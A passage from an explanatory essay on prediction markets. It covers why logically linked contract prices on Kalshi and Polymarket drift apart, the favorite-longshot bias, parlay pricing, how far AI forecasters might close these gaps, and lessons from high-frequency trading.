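There are also good reasons for some of these barriers. South Korea has limited the movement of money partly because a sudden flight of foreign lenders nearly bankrupted it in 1997. Beber and Pagano's evidence gives less support to short-selling bans. The arguments for restricting prediction markets are about fraud and gambling. Tupikova (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Polymarket dropped a control against money laundering while fraudsters were running $10 million through the platform. The Defiant describes over 1,100 promotional videos, many showing creators celebrating wins on bets they had never placed. Marketing of that kind would bring in the noise traders from whom good forecasters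 earn their money, so regulators may most want to stop the betting that makes these markets profitable to correct.

Accurate prices can do harm as well. If soldiers could trade freely on a secret raid, a rising price might warn the target.

The Supreme Court may decide how much of the American market stays open. Vladeck thinks the Court will have to take a Kalshi case, possibly in its current term. If the states win, Kalshi could lose its sports customers in much of the country. Few people need a superhuman forecast of a football game, but sports make up most of Kalshi's trading, and the fees presumably help keep its contracts on recessions and epidemics running.

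## Why do prices that must logically agree stay apart?

Prices can also disagree when the law lets everyone trade. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a contract on each pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The three contracts should together cost a dollar. If they cost 97 cents, anyone can find the mistake by adding the three prices. A better forecast wouldn't help, so gaps like this show how much obstacles other than poor forecasts matter.

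### Contracts that have to add up

A YES share and a NO share in the same contract are together worth $1, since exactly one of them pays out. Polymarket will exchange a dollar for such a pair, or a pair for a dollar, at any time. It also uses one order book for both sides, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents is also an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. This leaves little room for the two prices to add up to anything other than $1.

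Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, searched 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games for price gaps. They found seven in 3,042 markets, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Even these may not have been real. The 3.6 seconds mostly reflects how often the researchers looked, because they checked each market once every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds and assumed that a gap lasted until the next check. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, recorded 308 million messages from Polymarket's live feed over a week in May 2026. They found that the two sides mirrored each other exactly except in 20 isolated instances, which they attribute to the feed.

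Contracts on different candidates can drift apart more easily, because each has its own order book. Let $Y_A$ and $N_A$ be what a YES and a NO on candidate A pay, and likewise for B and C. Exactly one candidate wins, so $Y_A+Y_B+Y_C=1$. Two NO contracts then pay

$$N_A+N_B=(1-Y_A)+(1-Y_B)=2-(1-Y_C)=1+Y_C$$

So a NO on A and a NO on B are worth exactly as much as a dollar and a YES on C. Gebele and colleagues check this for each possible winner:

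| Winner | NO on A | NO on B | Both NOs | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

By the same reasoning, one NO on each of $n$ candidates pays $n-1$ dollars, because all but one of them lose.

### A conversion that works in one direction

Since November 2023, traders on Polymarket have been able to use this identity before anyone knows the winner. They can exchange a NO on A and a NO on B for $1 and a YES on C, but they can't do the reverse.

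Suppose a NO on A costs 55 cents, a NO on B costs 62 cents, and someone is bidding 20 cents for a YES on C. A trader can buy the two NOs for $1.17, convert them into $1 and a YES on C, and sell the YES for 20 cents. The trade makes three cents and frees the money within seconds. Because the order books are mirrored, these prices are equivalent to bids of 45, 38 and 20 cents for the three YES contracts, which add up to $1.03.

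Now suppose the YES contracts are on sale for 45, 35 and 17 cents, or 97 cents in total. Buying all three also guarantees a three-cent profit, but the dollar arrives only at resolution. If the trader can earn a yearly return $r$ elsewhere and resolution is $T$ years away, the purchase is worthwhile only when

$$\text{cost of the set} < \frac{1}{(1+r)^T}$$

To earn more than 6% a year, a trader has to buy the set for less than 99.5 cents if the question resolves in a month, 94 cents if it resolves in a year, and 84 cents if it resolves in three years. So if the exchange pays no interest, YES prices on a question that resolves in 2029 could add up to 85 cents without attracting any traders. If they added up to $1.03, somebody would correct them today.

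Gebele and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment. In order books from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes in which the YES prices added up to too little after fees, and only 36 in which they added up to too much. If bettors favor YES too much, as Bartlett and O'Hara found on Kalshi, the sum should be too high more often than too low. The opposite result makes it more likely that the conversion keeps the sum from rising above a dollar.

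Gebele and colleagues reconstructed trades in 32,702 events and estimated that traders made $1.086 million by converting contracts and about $32,000 by buying complete sets and waiting for resolution. Conversion produced 97% of the combined profit, although price gaps that allowed it were rare, presumably because traders took the profit as soon as one appeared. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 20 cents later and 8 cents by early 2026.

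This evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Gebele and colleagues point out. They had no full order books for the period in which most of the profit arose, so they couldn't match profits to particular gaps. They estimated the value of some contracts that traders kept after converting. They also left out $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, because it looked like money moving between related accounts. The gaps that conversion can close seemed to disappear faster, with a median of 8 seconds against 16, but the 8-second median comes from only five episodes. Both medians exclude the 366 of 624 episodes that were already open when an hour's recording began and still open when it ended.

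A conversion like this needs no forecast, only a change to the exchange's software. Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype of the reverse conversion, which took about a tenth more processing than the existing one for an event with five outcomes. The reverse conversion needs a final list of candidates, because Polymarket reserves some contracts for names it may add later, and a trader who received a NO on an unused placeholder would get a free dollar. Kalshi instead keeps the contracts as they are and returns the part of a trader's collateral that the contracts are certain to pay back.

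### Fees and spreads

Freeing the collateral isn't always enough to bring prices into line. In April 2016 the economist Rajiv Sethi (2016) noticed that PredictIt's prices for the presidential election implied probabilities that added up to 108%. One NO contract on each of the three listed outcomes cost $1.96 in total, and together they were certain to pay $2. PredictIt required traders to put up only the most they could lose, so without fees the trade would have required no money.

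But PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning contract and didn't reduce the fee for losses on the others. Suppose the NO that lost had cost 60 cents. The two winners then made 64 cents, the fee was 6.4 cents, and the four-cent gain became a loss of 2.4 cents. The trade made money only if the losing NO had cost less than 36 cents. The three cost $1.96 together, so at least one must have cost more than that, and the trade was no longer riskless.

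Costs also grow with the number of contracts. According to *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), the midpoints between buying and selling prices on Polymarket added up to about a dollar on average between late 2022 and March 2026. Someone who bought YES on every outcome paid more than a dollar, and the excess grew with the number of outcomes. If each of 20 candidates costs one cent more than the midpoint, buying the whole set is profitable only when the midpoints add up to less than 80 cents.

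### One event on two exchanges

Nobody will merge a YES from Kalshi with a NO from Polymarket into a dollar, so a trader who buys both has to hold them until resolution or hope to sell them at better prices. In the first section's example, YES on the EU contract cost 40 cents on one exchange and NO cost 55 on another. Buying both earns a sure five cents, but over three years that is only 1.7% a year. By the formula for complete sets, a trader who can earn 6% elsewhere would buy the pair only for less than 84 cents. So the two exchanges' prices could stay 16 cents apart even if nobody charged a fee or doubted the payout.

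Gebele and Matthes (2026) measured the gaps between such prices in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*. They collected 102,275 events, excluding sports, from ten platforms and found that about 6% had the same or a logically linked event on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices were typically 2–4% away from agreement after trading costs, and the same platform often had the higher price for most of a contract's life.

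Lock-up can't explain gaps of this size. The linked events typically stayed open for several weeks, and a three-cent profit on 97 cents over five weeks is equivalent to 37% a year. In a simulation that started in 2022, a trader who always put everything into the matched pair with the highest yearly return, and held it to resolution, multiplied the money by 13 in 800 days with only 15 trades. The simulation included fees and typical spreads, but it assumed that the trader could legally use every platform and buy as much as the strategy required. The second assumption gets less plausible as the money grows.

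Keeping money on two exchanges is also risky. In *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, Rothschild and Pennock studied gaps between Intrade, a small prediction market, and the larger betting exchange Betfair. The two used different currencies, so currency movements could wipe out the profit, and some traders feared that one exchange would close while holding their money. Intrade did stop trading in March 2013. A trader who thought there was a 3% chance of losing everything on one exchange would have had little reason to trade on a three-cent gap.

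### Contracts that only look alike

Many apparent mispricings are gaps between contracts that pay out on different events. Both Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. Suppose a trader buys YES on "40 degrees or more" on Polymarket and NO on the matching Kalshi contract for 92 cents in total. If the high is 41 in Central Park and 39 at LaGuardia, neither contract pays out and the trader loses all 92 cents.

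Differences in the rules can matter even for a closely watched event. In 2024, Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on whether Donald Trump would win the presidential election. Polymarket's depended on whether the major news networks called the race for Trump, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated in January. Before election night, the two prices were about three cents apart on average after costs, and for a while they were seven cents apart. Combined trading in the two contracts exceeded $4 billion.

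Suppose a trader paid 97 cents for YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi. The pair paid as follows:

| | Trump is inaugurated | Trump is not inaugurated |
|---|---|---|
| Networks call the race for Trump | $1 | $2 |
| Networks don't call it for Trump | $0 | $1 |

The trader loses everything only if the networks call the race for someone else and Trump takes office anyway. Gebele and Matthes treat this trade as riskless and mention the exception in a footnote, which seems reasonable.

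But if the prices were reversed, the trader would need YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket. That pair pays nothing if the networks call the race for Trump but he is never inaugurated. Trump was 78, and an average American man of that age has about a 1% chance of dying in the eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration. That risk alone would reduce the expected profit from a three-cent gap by about one cent.

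The wait also depended on the winner. For a trader with YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi, Polymarket would pay the dollar soon after election night if Trump won, while Kalshi would pay it in January if he lost. Gebele and Matthes calculate that the trade earned from a few percent to several hundred percent a year, depending on the size of the price gap and the length of the wait.

### Agreement doesn't mean accuracy

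Closing such a gap makes prices consistent, but they can still be wrong. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, reports that Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang compared prediction markets during the 2024 campaign and found that Polymarket, the most visible and most heavily traded, was the least accurate. The platforms listed different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Hunter Ng and colleagues found that Polymarket's prices tended to move before Kalshi's during the same election, so the market that moved first may also have been less accurate.

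Suppose an event has a 52% chance of happening, and YES costs 52 cents on Kalshi and 60 cents on Polymarket. An arbitrageur who knows only that the prices should be equal buys YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket until they match. If Polymarket is three times as deep, its price moves a third as far, and the two meet at 58 cents. Kalshi's price was right before the trade and is now six cents too high. A better forecast helps here, because a trader who had one would then buy NO on both exchanges and move both prices toward 52 cents.

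### How much money is there in logical gaps?

The amounts involved can be small, as in contracts on basketball games. A team that wins by two or more points has also won the game, so a contract on the team winning by two or more can't be worth more than a contract on the team winning. If the two-point contract costs more, a trader can buy YES on the team to win and NO on the team to win by two or more. At least one of these pays whatever happens, and both pay if the team wins by exactly one point.

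Cheng and colleagues found 290 chances to buy such a pair for less than a dollar, nearly all of them during play and mostly near the end of a game. In-game gaps lasted a median of 16 seconds. The typical profit was 1% of the money spent, and none of the pairs paid $2. In 77% of cases, too few contracts were available at the best prices to spend $100. A trader who spent up to $100 on each pair would have made $560 in a month. Buying everything available at the best prices would have made $2,033, while bets on the winners of about as many games totaled $251 million.

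The best-known estimate for Polymarket as a whole is much larger. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo et al., 2025) estimated that traders had extracted about $40 million from inconsistent prices in the year to April 2025. Gebele and colleagues applied their own method to the same period and got $291,424, less than 1% as much.

The two figures measure different things. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader converted contracts within about ten seconds of buying them or bought a complete set within ten minutes. Saguillo's team grouped everything an account bought within about half an hour, and let it skip unlikely outcomes. Under that rule, somebody who buys YES at 40 cents and then NO at 55 cents 25 minutes later counts as an arbitrageur, even though the price of NO could have risen in the meantime. Market makers, who buy both sides as orders arrive, would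 also count. The larger figure probably includes a lot of profit from taking risks, and the smaller one misses some slower arbitrage. Even $40 million is only about 1% of the $3.3 billion traded on Polymarket's presidential contract alone.

### Links that nobody has listed

The price gaps described so far involve contracts that the exchange groups together or that a person could easily match. But many contracts on different pages are also logically linked, and no list of these links exists. In the Dallas example from an earlier section, a contract on more than three inches of rain cost more than one on more than two inches.

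A general test covers all such cases. It starts with a list of what each contract pays in every possible outcome. For the two rain contracts, listing "more than two inches" first, the possible payoffs in dollars are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Prices are consistent if some set of probabilities for the outcomes makes each price equal to its contract's expected payoff. The first contract pays whenever the second does, so its price must be at least as high, and prices of 90 and 95 cents fail the test. The trader can then buy YES on the first for 90 cents and NO on the second for 5, and is certain to get at least a dollar. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) explains that, for any number of contracts, if the prices fail the test, some combination of trades makes a sure profit, as long as the trader can buy enough at the quoted prices.

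The hard part is finding which contracts are logically linked. Among 255,000 contracts there are more than 32 billion pairs, and some links involve many contracts at once. In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Shi and colleagues (2026) used exchange data and the contracts' wording to find 1.9 million logical relations, then replayed Polymarket's full order books. An ideal trader who took every opportunity and reinvested the money when contracts resolved would have earned a riskless 3.5% a week after spreads and fees.

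At that rate money would grow sixfold in a year, but nobody could keep compounding it because the contracts on offer limit how much a trader can use. The simulated trader also had no competitors. The figure covers only sets that had already resolved, so it excludes those that pay out in 2029, which would tie up money for far longer.

According to the abstract, gaps also lasted longer, and fewer traders pursued them, when the relation was harder to find or the trades were more expensive to carry out. If gaps last partly because relations are hard to find, AI that makes them easier to find should close some of the gaps.

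### Which gaps would AI close?

Gebele and Matthes have already shown that language models can do much of the reading. They sorted the events by topic and date, picked the 20 likeliest matches for each event by similarity in meaning, and had a language model compare the rules of each candidate pair. The whole search took about 200 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words), which would cost $200 at a dollar per million. Fewer than 2% of the results were false matches, with models no newer than 2025.

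A trader might still worry that false matches are concentrated among the largest price gaps, since contracts on different questions often have different prices. Suppose a model declares 1,000 pairs identical and is wrong about 20 of them. If ten of those 20 show a ten-cent gap, but only 49 of the 980 real matches do, then about one in six of these gaps comes from a false match. This danger is modest on the evidence so far. Gebele and Matthes later compared the matched contracts' rules and, where they could, the outcomes, and the only mismatch they noticed was the New York weather contracts. Their human checker had missed it too, but a superhuman reader would probably catch it.

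AI forecasters could also create inconsistencies. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities for share prices expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. They often did, and more so when the questions had many logical links. If traders ask a model about each of ten candidates separately and bet on the answers, they may make the prices inconsistent. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, though, and a short program can check that ten probabilities add up to 100%.

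An exchange could run such a program itself. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), an automated market maker regularly checks its prices against the list of possible payoffs and moves them to the nearest consistent set. Somebody has to write that list, and a language model could do it. But on order books like Kalshi's and Polymarket's, traders have to make the corrections.

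AI doesn't make the order books deeper, either. But collecting a few cents thousands of times might be worthwhile for a computer, and competition between computers would then keep the gaps short-lived.

A trader who understands the rules perfectly also faces the risk that the two exchanges will apply them differently. Suppose the EU contracts on both exchanges ask whether a country has "joined" by the end of 2029. Its leaders sign the treaty in November 2029, and it takes effect in January 2030. A committee at Kalshi decides what Kalshi's contract pays. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an answer, and others have two hours to dispute it. The exchanges could reach different answers, and a trader with YES on one and NO on the other could lose both bets. A superhuman forecaster might put the chance of that at 2%, but the trader would still need a price gap of more than two cents to make the trade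 worthwhile.

For contracts that resolve within a few weeks, AI should remove most gaps larger than the fees and spreads, because finding and checking the logical links between contracts seems to have been a large part of the problem. It would do much less for the 2029 contract, whose price can differ by up to 16 cents between two exchanges even when every trader knows it. That gap would narrow sooner if the exchanges paid interest on collateral or let traders offset a position on one against a position on the other.

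## Why do some prediction-market odds stay wrong?

Prices on related events can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be poor estimates of how likely each event is. Researchers have known about one such error in gamblers' odds since the 1940s, and it still appears on Kalshi and Polymarket.

### Overpriced longshots

Gamblers call an unlikely winner a longshot and a likely one a favorite. The *favorite-longshot bias* is the tendency of longshots to cost too much and favorites too little. Richard Griffith described it in American racetrack betting in 1949.

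Bettors may misjudge the odds and treat a 2% chance as if it were 4%. Or they may know the odds and pay extra for a small chance of a big win, as lottery players do. Both theories can explain the same racetrack odds, so in 2010 the economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers tested them on more complicated bets, such as picking the first two horses in order. The theories imply different prices for these bets, and the actual prices fit the misjudgment theory better.

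Someone who buys longshots because they misjudge the odds might stop after reading a good AI forecast, but someone who enjoys betting on longshots will keep buying them. The price will then fall only if other traders sell enough.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) measures the bias with over 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts at ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. These returns come from pricing errors of only a few cents. A five-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is two cents too expensive, but its buyers lose 40% on average. A 95-cent contract that pays out 98% of the time is three cents too cheap and earns about 3%.

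Returns also depended on how people traded. *Takers*, who accept an existing offer, lost 31% on the average contract, and *makers*, who post an offer and wait, lost 10%. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce these results in a model only by assuming that traders overestimate small chances, judging a 5% chance to be about 9% on average. Without that assumption, makers in the model earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, where real makers lost the most.

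Misjudgment explains Polymarket's prices less well. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. People lost 19 cents of every dollar they spent on longshots, contracts priced below ten cents, and earned 0.8 cents per dollar on contracts at 90 cents or more. The longshot figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. Results also varied widely by subject, with longshot buyers losing 46 cents per dollar in politics and 72 in finance, while sports showed no bias. If people generally misjudge small chances, the bias should appear in sports too.

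Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. The most experienced fifth of accounts lost 22 cents per dollar on longshots.

### A quarter of a cent

These percentages make the opportunity look bigger than it is. On average, people on Polymarket paid 1.17 cents for a longshot that was worth about 0.94 cents. A trader who bought NO at 98.83 cents would have made an average of 0.23 cents per contract, or 0.23%. Money in a safe account at 4% a year earns that in three weeks. So unless a contract resolved within three weeks, the average error was too small to be worth correcting, even without fees.

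An AI forecaster could do better by selling only the most overpriced longshots, and it might also do better with other contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle of the price range, where contracts costing 60 to 65 cents paid out about seven percentage points more often than their prices implied, a return of more than 10%. But the calculation weights every contract equally, so many of these errors may be in markets with too little trading for anyone to earn much.

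There is little evidence so far that AI traders have reduced the bias. The regressions by Bürgi and colleagues imply that a 95-cent contract earned about 4.3 cents more than a five-cent one in 2024, and only 1.9 cents more in the first four months of 2025. But the gap had also been low in 2022, at 2.1 cents, before it rose again. On Polymarket, longshots bought in the first quarter of 2026 were still losing money, although many of those contracts had yet to resolve. Neither study can identify which traders used AI.

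Whelan, a coauthor of the Kalshi paper, predicted in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that both biases and fees will decline over time. The two are connected in the model in Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, where charging fees creates a form of the bias in an otherwise accurate market. Fees can't be the whole cause, since longshots also lost money in Polymarket's fee-free markets.

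### Parlays

A *parlay* is a bet that several events will all happen. If three teams in separate games each have a 60% chance of winning, the chance that all three win is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A fair parlay that pays $1 if they all win therefore costs 21.6 cents. In this way, a bettor can combine three favorites into a longshot.

Kalshi introduced parlays in late September 2025, and in six months they grew from under 3% of its trading volume to about 22% (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026, *LOPMM*). In one week of September 2026, people made 11.4 million trades on 5.76 million different parlays. That is about two trades per parlay, too few for a crowd to settle on a price. Instead, bettors request quotes from professional market makers.

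*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) tested whether these quotes were fair by comparing the prices of 12,639 parlay trades on separate games with the product of the individual games' prices. Parlays on two to four games cost about as much as this product. Those on eight games typically cost 7% more, and those on eleven cost 31% more, although fewer than 70 trades covered eleven games.

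Moshrefi also found that parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, which is harder to interpret. A 30-cent parlay probably covers two or three games, and the prices of such parlays matched the product of the individual games' prices. If those prices were accurate, as Moshrefi found for that stage of a game, about 30% of the parlays should have won. The trades all came from one 15-day period and many must have shared the same games, so a few surprising results could explain the gap.

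Bettors have lost a lot of money on Kalshi parlays. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* (2026) puts retail bettors' losses at $117 million in the first four months of the year. A later headline figure was $294 million, and ON360's *Kalshi parlay bettors losing far more than headline 294m figure suggests* reports findings that the true losses were much larger.

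Some apparent errors in sports odds may be impossible to exploit. In the last ten minutes before hockey contracts closed, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won, so the leading teams were too cheap. This doesn't fit Moshrefi's suggestion that people with losing bets were overpaying to insure themselves by betting on the other team, which would have made the leading teams too expensive.

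A simpler explanation is that nobody knows in advance which ten minutes will be the last. If the trailing team ties the game, overtime begins and the contract stays open, so bets made before the tie may no longer fall within the final ten minutes. Most bets in the final ten minutes therefore come from games without a comeback. A superhuman forecaster watching the game couldn't profit from this pattern, because it would have to know when the game would end.

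### Impossible events two years away

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Moon leaves its orbit within two years. Everybody knows that YES is worth nothing. A trader can bet against it by buying NO, which will pay $1 in two years. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, that dollar is worth 92.5 cents today. Buying NO is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 92.5 cents, which means YES costs more than 7.5 cents. If enthusiasts keep the price of YES at seven cents, no sensible trader will correct it unless they expect it to fall well before the two years end.

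More generally, the highest price that an impossible event can keep is

$$p_{\max} = 1-\left(\frac{1+i}{1+r}\right)^{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of years to resolution, $r$ is what the trader can earn elsewhere and $i$ is the interest, if any, that the exchange pays on the value of open positions. The table gives this price in cents.

| Time to resolution | 4% elsewhere, no interest | 4% elsewhere, exchange pays 3% | 20% elsewhere, no interest | 20% elsewhere, exchange pays 3% |
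|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One year | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Two years | 7.5 | 1.9 | 30.6 | 26.3 |
| Five years | 17.8 | 4.7 | 59.8 | 53.4 |

Paying interest on positions would remove most of the error if ordinary savers were the ones correcting the odds. It would remove much less if the correction relied on a fund that can earn 20% a year from its other forecasts.

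Lock-up also creates something that looks like the favorite-longshot bias, even if nobody misjudges the odds. Suppose an event two years away has a 5% chance of happening and the exchange pays no interest. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, informed traders will buy YES only below 4.6 cents and bet against it only when YES costs more than 12.2 cents. The price can therefore be about seven cents too high but less than half a cent too low. For an event with a 95% chance, the range is 87.8 to 95.4 cents, so the price can be much too low but only slightly too high.

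According to Bürgi and colleagues, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that longshots on the prediction market InTrade were too expensive and favorites too cheap when contracts were far from closing, but that prices near closing showed no significant error. Page and Clemen suggested that the delay in payment might explain this pattern.

Newer data suggest that delay is only part of it. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le describes the error with a slope $b$:

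$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \approx b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the price and $q$ is how often such contracts pay out. A slope of 1 means that prices are accurate, and a higher slope means that they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 for contracts with more than a month to go. With a slope of 1.32, ten-cent contracts pay out about 5% of the time. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would ignore an error of that size only if the contract had about 16 months or more left. A trader who wanted 20% a year would ignore it with three or four months left.

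Political prices were wrong even close to resolution. By Le's slope, a contract that traded at 70 cents a week before resolution had about an 83% chance of paying out, and a week's interest can't explain a 13-cent error. But political contracts often depend on the same few events. The slopes were especially high for contracts on the Electoral College, which all resolved with the 2024 election. When Le accounted for this overlap, the uncertainty in the slopes was roughly 50 times larger than if every trade had been independent.

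Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% in weather, so the political contracts were underpriced and the weather contracts overpriced. An AI forecaster that knew the record for each subject could correct for these differences, which would give it an advantage over traders who sell every longshot.

### Betting on the ruling

Traders are paid according to the exchange's ruling, which can differ from what happened. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reports that Kalshi incorrectly graded contracts on NFL futures, which are long-range bets on American football results, and wasn't paying traders who had forecast the results correctly. It argues that Kalshi should have covered the cost, since the sums were too small for this to be a hard decision.

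Mistakes like this most endanger traders who bet against longshots. A trader who buys NO at 97 cents on an impossible event makes three cents if the ruling is correct and loses 97 if it is wrong, so a 3% chance of a wrong ruling wipes out the expected profit. If the chance is 1%, YES is worth one cent even though the event can't happen. That price overstates the event's probability, but no trader can profit from correcting it.

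An AI forecaster may be good at predicting rulings when the written rules settle the question. The agent that Gu and colleagues tested on Kalshi made money by noticing that the president had signed an executive order a day too early to count. AI forecasters will do worse when a committee has to interpret a vague phrase, and they have little chance of predicting a clerical mistake. Exchanges could reduce the risk by having AI systems look for ambiguities in the rules before trading starts.

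### Who will sell the longshots?

Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders hadn't removed the bias on Kalshi because the markets were small, the bets were risky, and people may not have known about it. Anyone can now read about the bias, and AI forecasters could reduce the risk by making many bets. Makers earned 2.6% on contracts at 50 cents or more, with a standard deviation of 33%, so it would take about 640 independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2.

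A trader who divides a fixed sum among 640 independent bets takes far less risk than one who puts it all on a single contract. The paper mentions the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who would refuse one such bet should also refuse many of them, but Samuelson was thinking of people who add more bets of the same size.

Market makers earn money from overpriced parlays, but competition can still push the prices down. A firm that supplied all the quotes would have little reason to lower them. If several firms quote 30 cents for a parlay that is worth 24, though, another can win the business by quoting 28 and still make four cents. Leonidas Mastrokostas, a market maker who told Bloomberg that he earns seven figures a month from Kalshi's parlays, argued that competition between makers means bettors will "ultimately lose less", as ON360 reports. He benefits if people believe this,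 but it makes economic sense. Cheap AI forecasts should let more firms quote, and a seller's money is tied up for only a few hours if the games are all on the same day. The markup on parlays is therefore one of the errors that AI seems most likely to shrink.

An automated market maker could do the same job without a firm behind each quote. Moshrefi and colleagues designed one that uses bets on single games and short parlays to price longer parlays. When they replayed the betting on 83 basketball games, their program earned $31 on parlays, while separate market makers for each parlay would have lost $174,050. They assumed that bettors would have made the same trades at the new prices. They also warn that traders might find sequences of bets that make the program lose money.

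Bettors may keep buying longshots however much advice they get. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* (October 2026) tells ordinary readers to stay away because they are up against professionals with AI. It cites *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that fewer than 2,000 of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts made 67% of the profits. But someone who spends $5 on parlays priced at 30 cents and worth 24 loses only a dollar on average, which is a low price for an evening's entertainment.

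Some longshot buyers plan to sell before the result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed a set of longshot purchases by makers and found that other people were paying about 7% more for the same contracts a day later. Holding until resolution would have lost 36%. The first buyers may not have been able to sell at the later prices, so the gain is uncertain. Still, purchases by accounts that later resold the same contract roughly broke even when valued at their final payouts, while those without a recorded sale lost 53%. A forecaster who can predict demand for longshots might therefore buy them and resell them before the result, which would make the price less accurate.

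The biggest difficulty is how much money it takes to bet against longshots. Suppose recreational bettors spend $1 million on five-cent contracts that are worth three cents. They buy 20 million contracts, and the traders on the other side have to put up 95 cents for each, or $19 million. Those traders' expected profit is $400,000, or 2.1%. If the contracts resolve within a month, that is an excellent return, and AI forecasters should compete for it until the price is close to three cents. If they resolve in two years, the return is only about 1% a year. In some events, Polymarket lets traders convert contracts on rival outcomes and get some of their money back early, but longshot buyers lost 26 cents per dollar in those events, compared with 10 cents in others. The events differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that conversion is useless.

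## Did earlier algorithmic trading make markets efficient?

Computers have beaten people at parts of trading since the 1980s, so economists have had decades to measure their effect on prices. Share prices now react to public news in a fraction of a second, and trading has become much cheaper. It is far less clear that prices have become a better guide to how companies will do over the next few years.

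### A faster race for the same prize

A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, trades in Chicago, and a fund that owns the same shares trades in the New York area. When the future jumps before the fund's price moves, a trader can buy the fund, sell the future and keep the difference without forecasting anything. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, timed these gaps. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago to New York, so traders had little room left to get faster.

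The typical profit per gap barely changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract, but traders were spending heavily to capture it sooner. In 2010 one company finished a cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Competition usually shrinks a profit, but Budish and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so here because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms watch the Chicago price, and one of them has posted an offer in New York to sell the fund. When the Chicago price jumps, that firm sends a message to cancel its offer and the other nine send messages to buy. The seller loses this race nine times out of ten, and market makers charge all their customers a wider spread to cover such losses. An eleventh firm would make the race more crowded, but there would still be an outdated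 offer to take whenever the Chicago price jumped.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. The seller would have time to cancel. If it didn't cancel, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price to the right level.

Ordinary trading records show only who won a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. Each of the largest British shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

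The winners' profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 42 pence on £10,000 of shares. At that rate, winners would make about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. At human speed, though, linked prices in these markets are consistent with each other.

### What fast machines did for everyone else

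Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in each change to the best buying and selling prices. The exchange replaced the typing with software that year, starting with six stocks on January 29 and finishing on May 27. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used the staggered switch to compare stocks that already had the software with stocks that didn't.

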